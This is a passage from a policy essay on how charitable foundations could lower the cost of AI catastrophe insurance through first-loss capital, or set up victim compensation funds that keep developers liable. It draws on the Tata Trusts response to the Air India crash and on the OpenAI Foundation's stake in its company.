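A foundation could provide first-loss capital, which pays claims before other investors lose anything, instead of owning an insurer. In the earlier example, catastrophe bond investors charged $500 million a year for $10 billion of cover, although they had only a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it all. If a foundation supplied $2 billion of that cover for its expected loss of $2 million a year, and investors charged the same rate as before for the other $8 billion, the total price would fall to $402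 million a year.

The foundation would in effect be giving developers $98 million a year. A charity may benefit private companies only incidentally while pursuing its charitable purpose, so the foundation's directors would need a good reason for the gift. They could offer the cheaper cover only to developers that accepted independent inspections and shared reports of their failures. The foundation would also have to hold its $2 billion in cash or safe bonds, because a promise backed by shares in AI developers might be worthless after a disaster.

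Free first-loss capital can weaken a developer's reasons to take care, just as a government bailout can, but a small amount might do little harm. If a foundation promised to pay the first $10 billion of a $100 billion disaster, a developer with $100 billion would still buy the $300 million precaution, because it would save the developer about $450 million a year. The developer would no longer buy it if the foundation promised more than $40 billion.

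A foundation could set up its own fund to compensate victims. Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, owns most of Tata Sons, the parent of Air India. After an Air India plane crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025 and killed 260 people, Tata Trusts and Tata Sons each pledged 2.5 billion rupees (about $29 million) to a trust for the victims. The families could still seek the compensation the airline legally owed them.

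An AI fund should preserve the developer's liability in the same way. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation paid $10 billion in damages that OpenAI Group owed and could afford. The Foundation owns about 22 per cent of the company, so roughly $7.8 billion of the benefit would go to Microsoft, employees and other investors. Not For Private Gain already objects to the Foundation spending money on projects that the company could have funded itself, and this payment would be a much larger example.

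The fund could avoid this by paying victims quickly and taking over their legal claims. If it paid $5 billion of claims in full, it would then claim that sum from the developer. A solvent developer would have to repay it all. In the earlier bankruptcy example, where creditors received 48 cents per dollar claimed, the fund would recover $2.4 billion. Victims would not have to wait years for the bankruptcy to end. The developer would owe as much as it would have without the fund, so it would have the same reason to take care.

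The fund would also need rules about whom to help. American charities usually have to base disaster aid on people's needs, while courts base damages on what people have lost. A wealthy investor who lost $10 million might therefore receive nothing from the fund, while a family that lost its only income could receive help even if no developer was legally liable. The fund could also help with harms that liability insurance doesn't cover, such as damage that nobody can trace to a particular developer. But $5 billion would cover only a twentieth of a $100 billion disaster, and the fund would need the money before the disaster happened.
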